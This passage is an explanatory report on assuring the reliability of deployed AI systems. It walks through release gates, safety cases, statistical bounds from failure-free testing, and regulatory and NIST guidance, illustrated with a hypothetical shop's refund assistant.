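Grouping by risk was useful in their small trial with seven Claude models. Code for logging in and for database queries mostly stayed stable between models, but output that had to follow a strict data format did not. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Either could break a program that depends on the reply, even if the content is good. The researchers set their limits by intuition and acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to choose limits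 that balance false alarms against missed regressions.

The gate can block a move to a new model that the shop chooses to make, but not an update that the supplier makes without notice, because customers are already using the new version by the time the shop tests it. In that case the gate can only alert the shop to a problem, so the shop needs a fallback that it can switch to quickly. It has to test the fallback regularly too, since a model from a second supplier may also have changed.

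Running the full suite every hour would be expensive, so the shop could run a one-token identity test hourly and the full suite whenever that test raises an alarm. It should also run the full suite on a schedule, perhaps weekly, because the one-token test can miss a fault that affects few requests or appears only late in a conversation. Drift detectors on customers' messages complement both, since the messages can change while the model stays the same.

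### Gaps in monitoring practice

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) collects the difficulties that practitioners report, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. It divides monitoring into six categories: whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure gives consistent service, how people interact with the system, security, compliance with rules and large-scale effects on society.

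The most basic gap is a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. Workshop participants were often unsure what to measure, and some did not know what to do after finding an anomaly. Tools that suit everyone are difficult to build because what to measure depends on the use. The shop can count wrong refunds, but the same software would not help a hospital monitor diagnoses. One participant complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results, a problem that LiveNerf avoids by publishing its standard errors.

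Monitoring can also conflict with privacy, as Anthropic found when its engineers could not read the conversations they needed. Other obstacles are cost, a shortage of qualified staff, competitive pressure to release quickly and systems that grow faster than people can review them. Infrastructure and compliance received less attention than other categories in both the workshops and the papers. This is worrying for infrastructure because Anthropic's 2025 faults were all infrastructure faults. However, Rao and colleagues counted how often people raised each topic and did not measure how much harm each gap causes.

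Customers also know little about the models they use, and the industry has no agreed way to share information about incidents. Incident databases each use their own criteria, and people are unsure where to report a model that behaves badly but has no security flaw. Suppliers largely decide what to disclose. Anthropic published detailed accounts of both sets of faults, but when Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

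## What test results contribute to assurance

Assurance is the practice of giving other people justified confidence in a system. When suppliers disclose little, customers have to judge how much confidence the available evidence justifies. The shop's engineers may trust their own release gate, but the finance director or an insurer will want to know why a clean test run in November shows that the assistant can safely pay refunds in December.

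### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as made up of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the assistant gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 refunds wrong". Evidence is a record that people can trust, such as a log of 3,000 simulated refund requests that produced no wrong payments.

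The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, it has to show that the simulated requests resemble real ones, that the oracle would have detected a wrong payment, and that customers use the version the shop tested. If any of these is false, the log is still accurate but does not support the claim. Pan and colleagues recommend that the written case also list the events that would make its evidence out of date, such as a change of model, tools or reference documents.

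Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers build a system to a precise specification and can freeze the design after approval. Lee and colleagues point out, however, that developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training, and that a supplier may update the model without the owner's consent. Often there is also no agreed right answer to test against, so the safety case relies on a comparison, such as "no worse than the staff who did this before". This is useful only if the owner knows how many mistakes the staff made.

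### A short safety case for the shop's assistant

Suppose the shop wants to claim that, for the next three months, the current version of the assistant will handle refunds of up to £100 for UK customers acceptably safely. The shop defines "acceptably safely" as sending fewer than 1 in 1,000 refunds to the wrong person or for the wrong amount, and never paying more than £100 without a person's approval.

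| Step in the argument | Evidence | Can tests support it? |
|---|---|---|
| An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable. | The owner's decision, informed by the cost of errors and the staff's own record | No |
| Requests over the next three months will resemble the test cases. | A comparison of the suite with recent traffic, and drift monitoring | Only for the past |
| Under those conditions, fewer than 1 in 1,000 refunds go wrong. | 3,000 independent simulated requests with no wrong payment | Yes |
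| The oracle recognises wrong payments. | Wrong payments planted on purpose, and a sample that staff graded | Only for the kinds of error somebody planted or found |
| The assistant cannot pay more than £100 alone. | A limit in the payment software, with a code review and conventional tests | Partly; the design matters more |
| Customers get the version that the shop tested. | Configuration records, identity tests and the supplier's contract | Only at the moment of the test |
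| Staff will notice and correct errors. | A rehearsal, and records of past incidents | Partly |

Tests can measure the error rate but not how much the errors matter, so the owner has to decide what rate is acceptable. At 400 refunds a week, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means about five wrong refunds in three months, costing at most about £520. The shop might accept that but not the same rate for replies that reveal a customer's address. A claim about those replies would need to be made separately, with its own evidence.

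The £100 limit strengthens this case more than thousands of extra test runs would, because the payment software enforces it whatever the model writes. Engineers can also check a few lines of ordinary code much more thoroughly than they can check a language model.

An independent reviewer should then try to find flaws in the argument. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) mentions Assurance 2.0, an approach in which the case explicitly includes "defeaters", or reasons why an argument might fail. A reviewer of the shop's case might find that no simulated customer paid with a gift card, or that the engineers removed two failures from the log as "test errors".

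Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited companies check whether a case is complete and its evidence authentic, and that a registry keep the approved versions. They illustrate their method with a government system for evaluating tenders. A single example can show that the method is usable, but not that it prevents failures.

### How much failure-free testing can establish

The shop's 3,000 test cases come from a simple formula. If each case fails independently with probability p, the chance that n cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

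(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n cases without a failure, the shop can rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure | Time to see the clean cases in live use, at 400 refunds a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 5 days |
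| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 7.5 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 75 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 144 years |

A good system can easily fail such a test. If the true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit of 1 in 10,000, the assistant has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without a failure. For an 80% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 134,000.

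The formula also depends on the assumptions in the argument. If the oracle catches only half of the wrong payments, the bound doubles, and the shop needs 60,000 clean cases to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. If the cases come in groups of five that always pass or fail together, 30,000 cases contain only 6,000 independent ones, which rule out a rate of 1 in 2,000. If the cases leave out a type of request, they provide no evidence about that type, however many cases the shop runs.

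Failures in real use often cluster too. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during tests on California public roads. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. Under the usual assumption of independence, Waymo's rate per mile seemed to be falling (z-score about −1.9). After the researchers allowed for the extra variation, the z-score was about −1.3, too weak to distinguish the trend from no change.

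Releasing a new version of the software weakens the reliability claim further. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that tests support such a claim only if they use the same version of the software. If the shop takes 75 weeks to observe 30,000 live refunds but changes its prompt every month, it never finishes testing any one version in live use.

### The 1993 arguments about very reliable software

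Engineers faced a much harder form of this problem in civil aircraft, where some equipment had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could establish such a low probability. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours, which would take 1.14 million years of testing with one copy or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

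Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to avoid that wait. One is to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as engineers remove its bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

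The other approach is to have several teams write the same program and use the majority result. If the programs fail independently, the calculated failure rate is extremely low. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The same problem arises when a shop uses a second model to check the assistant's refunds. If the assistant gets 1 in 100 refunds wrong and the checker misses 1 in 100 errors, multiplying the two rates gives 1 wrong refund in 10,000 that goes uncaught. That figure is valid only if the checker catches the assistant's errors at least as often as it catches errors in general. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so the shop has to measure how many of the assistant's actual errors the checker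 catches.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about testing and also considered design methods and arguments from good engineering practice. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they explain that combining these kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but that these claims can still fall several orders of magnitude short of the target. Society then has to use the system with limited confidence, do without it, or openly accept a less demanding target.

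Readers often thought the 1993 paper set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini say they never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

Large-scale testing is more practical for the shop. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing can establish very high reliability if a system receives few inputs and testers can run it much faster than real time. The shop can simulate a year's refunds in a few days by running many conversations at once. Littlewood and Strigini point out that once computers make such large tests feasible, the main doubts concern the test software and the oracle. The shop may therefore learn more by checking its simulated customers and its grading than by increasing the number of cases from 30,000 to 60,000.

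### Using evidence from before the test

Some researchers have responded to the 1993 arguments by taking into account what an assessor already knows. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a limited statement of prior confidence and assumes the least favourable prior beliefs consistent with it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method to self-driving cars, where the prior evidence might come from verifying a simple emergency-stop system.

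A simplified example shows what this can save. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any testing, that the assistant's rate of wrong payments is at most 1 in 100,000. The shop wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 if the assessor is right and just above 1 in 10,000 otherwise. With prior confidence θ, the confidence after n clean cases is then:

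θ(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [θ(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% after about 8,300 cases, compared with 30,000 under the simple formula. It takes about 17,300 cases with a prior confidence of 80% and about 32,700 with 50%, so a weak prior doesn't reduce the number of cases needed.

With this method, the case for reliability therefore depends much less on testing and much more on the prior. A shop might justify 90% confidence if its payment software can refund only the invoiced amount, and only to the card that paid for the order, but that confidence would be hard to justify for a language model whose refunds no other software checks. An independent reviewer should examine the reasons for the prior at least as closely as the test log.

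*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines tests whose results may depend on each other. It shows that an assessor needs a minimum level of confidence in the system before testing begins. Below that level, a long run of successes eventually lowers confidence, because it can also be a sign that the tests keep repeating each other. Each failure also greatly increases the amount of testing needed.

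The records also have to be detailed enough to distinguish types of failure. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a monitor in a self-driving car that makes 50,000 decisions, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not show how many were of each type. If the shop had four unspecified failures in 50,000 refund requests, the upper bound on the rate of wrong payments could range from about 1 in 17,000, if all four were wrongful refusals, to about 1 in 5,500, if all four were wrong payments. Salako and Muhammad show that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

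Prior evidence can also help after operating conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely in autumn and winter and will now drive in spring and summer. If an assessor has good reason to believe the new conditions are no worse, the earlier record reduces the new testing needed.

This assumption is harder to defend for a new model than for a new season, because a model can be better on average and still worse at gift-card refunds. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says that reusing data from earlier versions of machine-learning components is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain the models well enough. The shop can still use its evidence about parts that did not change, such as the payment limit.

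### How rules treat models that change

Regulators need a way to let developers improve a model without approving every update from scratch. The US Food and Drug Administration's final guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that manufacturers plan changes in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the application to sell the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

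For example, the manufacturer of a melanoma classifier might plan to retrain it on images from new cameras and release the new version only if its sensitivity on a fixed set of images does not fall by more than a stated margin. The manufacturer proposes the test and the margin, and FDA decides whether they are adequate. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also covers labelling, quality-system duties and the changes that still need a new submission. Such a plan suits a manufacturer that controls its model. It would be much harder to write for a device that relies on a rented model, because the manufacturer cannot describe an update it does not know about.

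Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The provider has to include the accuracy levels and the measures used to assess them in the system's instructions. The Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate, how many cases to test or how large a decline in performance matters.

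The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count, which resembles the FDA's approach. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance in use, following a written plan. The provider still has to decide which measures to watch and what should trigger an alarm.

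These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, the first delay happened mainly because the technical standards were late. Once the EU publishes these standards in its Official Journal, providers who follow them will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties (Data Protection Report, 2026).

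Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt as long as their design does not materially change. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, discusses the conditions for this grace period. According to Cooley, a system whose design changes significantly after the deadline must meet the full duties. This could discourage a provider from replacing an old model with a more reliable one.

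The shop's assistant would probably not be high-risk. If the shop sells in the EU, its main duty under the Act is to tell customers that they are talking to an AI system. A model that decided which customers could buy on credit would probably be high-risk.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the process of testing AI systems. Its overview part adapts general software-testing standards to AI, and other parts include work on verification and validation, simulated attacks and systems that generate text. The series can help a team plan and document its tests, but the team still has to choose the test cases, the method for judging whether outputs are correct, and the pass rate. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

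The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed a broader standard to connect with such documents. In a 2025 announcement, NIST described it as a framework that helps practitioners design tests for their own systems. The outline doesn't prescribe particular methods because they are changing so fast. That is reasonable for an international standard, but two companies could both follow it and produce results that nobody can compare.

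### NIST's draft guidance and the place of reliability

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for testing language models and agents with benchmarks. The draft describes how to set objectives and choose benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. NIST published it in January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. Companion reports cover statistics (AI 800-3) and monitoring (AI 800-4).

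Researchers at Princeton University argued in a comment that the draft should treat reliability as a separate objective alongside capability. They pointed out that NIST's own risk management framework already makes "valid and reliable" the basis of trustworthy AI and uses the traditional engineering definition of reliability. The draft focuses on capability, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness.

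The comment proposes that NIST make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats their number mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision. The draft's approach is reasonable for estimating an average precisely, but a team needs repeated runs to learn how predictably an agent fails. The right number of runs therefore depends on the objective, which is a good reason to name reliability as an objective at the start.

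The Princeton researchers also want reports to include the worst outcomes, the severity of failures and transcripts of what the agents did. They want claims to depend on how people will use the system. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to draft replies that staff check, but not to issue refunds on its own. These proposals would make reports more useful to the shop, though publishing transcripts could reveal test cases and private data.

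NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, announced in August as NIST AI 200-2, helps organisations design their own assessments. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". An organisation states its objectives, builds an assessment to match, takes the measurements and interprets the evidence. The assessment consists of "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the shop, an event might be a week of simulated refund requests, a tool might be the script that checks the database, and a block could cover the accuracy of payments.

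A commentator on Corporate Compliance Insights welcomes this order of work, having seen organisations become very good at proving they had completed an assessment without showing that it covered the right risk. Starting from objectives should help, but a team can still choose an objective it already knows it can meet.

Comments on TEVV-Athlon closed on 6 October 2026, and by early December no final version of either draft had appeared. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened another evaluation document for comment until 22 February. A company can use the drafts as checklists now, but it should record which version it followed.

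### Testing and certification by outsiders

A developer that tests its own product has an interest in good results, and its testers may share the builders' blind spots. An outside tester can test every developer's product on the same cases, which none of the developers has seen. In July 2026, NIST launched such a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that it will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it will begin with models that process both images and text, and the hidden data should make the results more objective than those of public benchmarks.

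Keeping test cases hidden prevents models from being trained on them. But a test that is the same for every supplier cannot include the shop's refund policy, prompt or payment software. Although it can help the shop choose a model, the shop still has to test the system its customers will use.

Results from different outside testers are comparable only if the testers agree on methods. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of public institutes from ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, completed its first shared guidance in July. The guidance from the network, now called NAAIMES (2026), does not cover interpreting results or testing agents. For agent reliability, it refers readers to other work, including NIST AI 800-2 and the paper by Rabanser and colleagues.

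Secret test methods are a worse obstacle than secret test cases. On 3 August 2026, the White House said that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures, or when companies would start using the framework. Without knowing the measures, a customer cannot tell whether a passing result concerns anything that matters to them.

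Testers can also have trouble getting the access they need. A tester who sees only a model's replies could not have identified most of Anthropic's serving faults, and privacy rules restrict access to customers' conversations. Thorough testing is also expensive. Checking 30,000 refund conversations at two minutes each would take a person 1,000 hours. Large suppliers can afford that more easily than small ones, so compulsory certification could reduce competition.

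Test results can also be out of date before anyone reads them, because suppliers sometimes change a model without notice. A certificate valid for a year could easily outlast the version it describes. Continuous outside testing would avoid this, but it costs more and requires the supplier's cooperation for as long as the service runs.

The most serious objection is that a certificate can create more confidence than its evidence supports. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers still disagreed in 2011 about how much reliability they could claim for a system based on its makers having followed IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that analyses behind claims of very rare accidents are often wrong, even when they are intensive, expensive and done in good faith.

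A developer can meet a standard without doing everything useful. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in some cases but not all, so standards are unlikely to require such measurement. A developer who only follows the standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk.

These objections apply more to a general seal of approval than to independent review. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the EU Act will let providers do the required assessment themselves, so an outside check may have to come from customers or insurers. The shop could pay a reviewer to challenge its safety case, regrade a random sample of replies and keep a few hundred hidden cases to run on every new version. The reviewer's report should give the version, the conditions of use, the size of the tests and the changes that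 would invalidate it.
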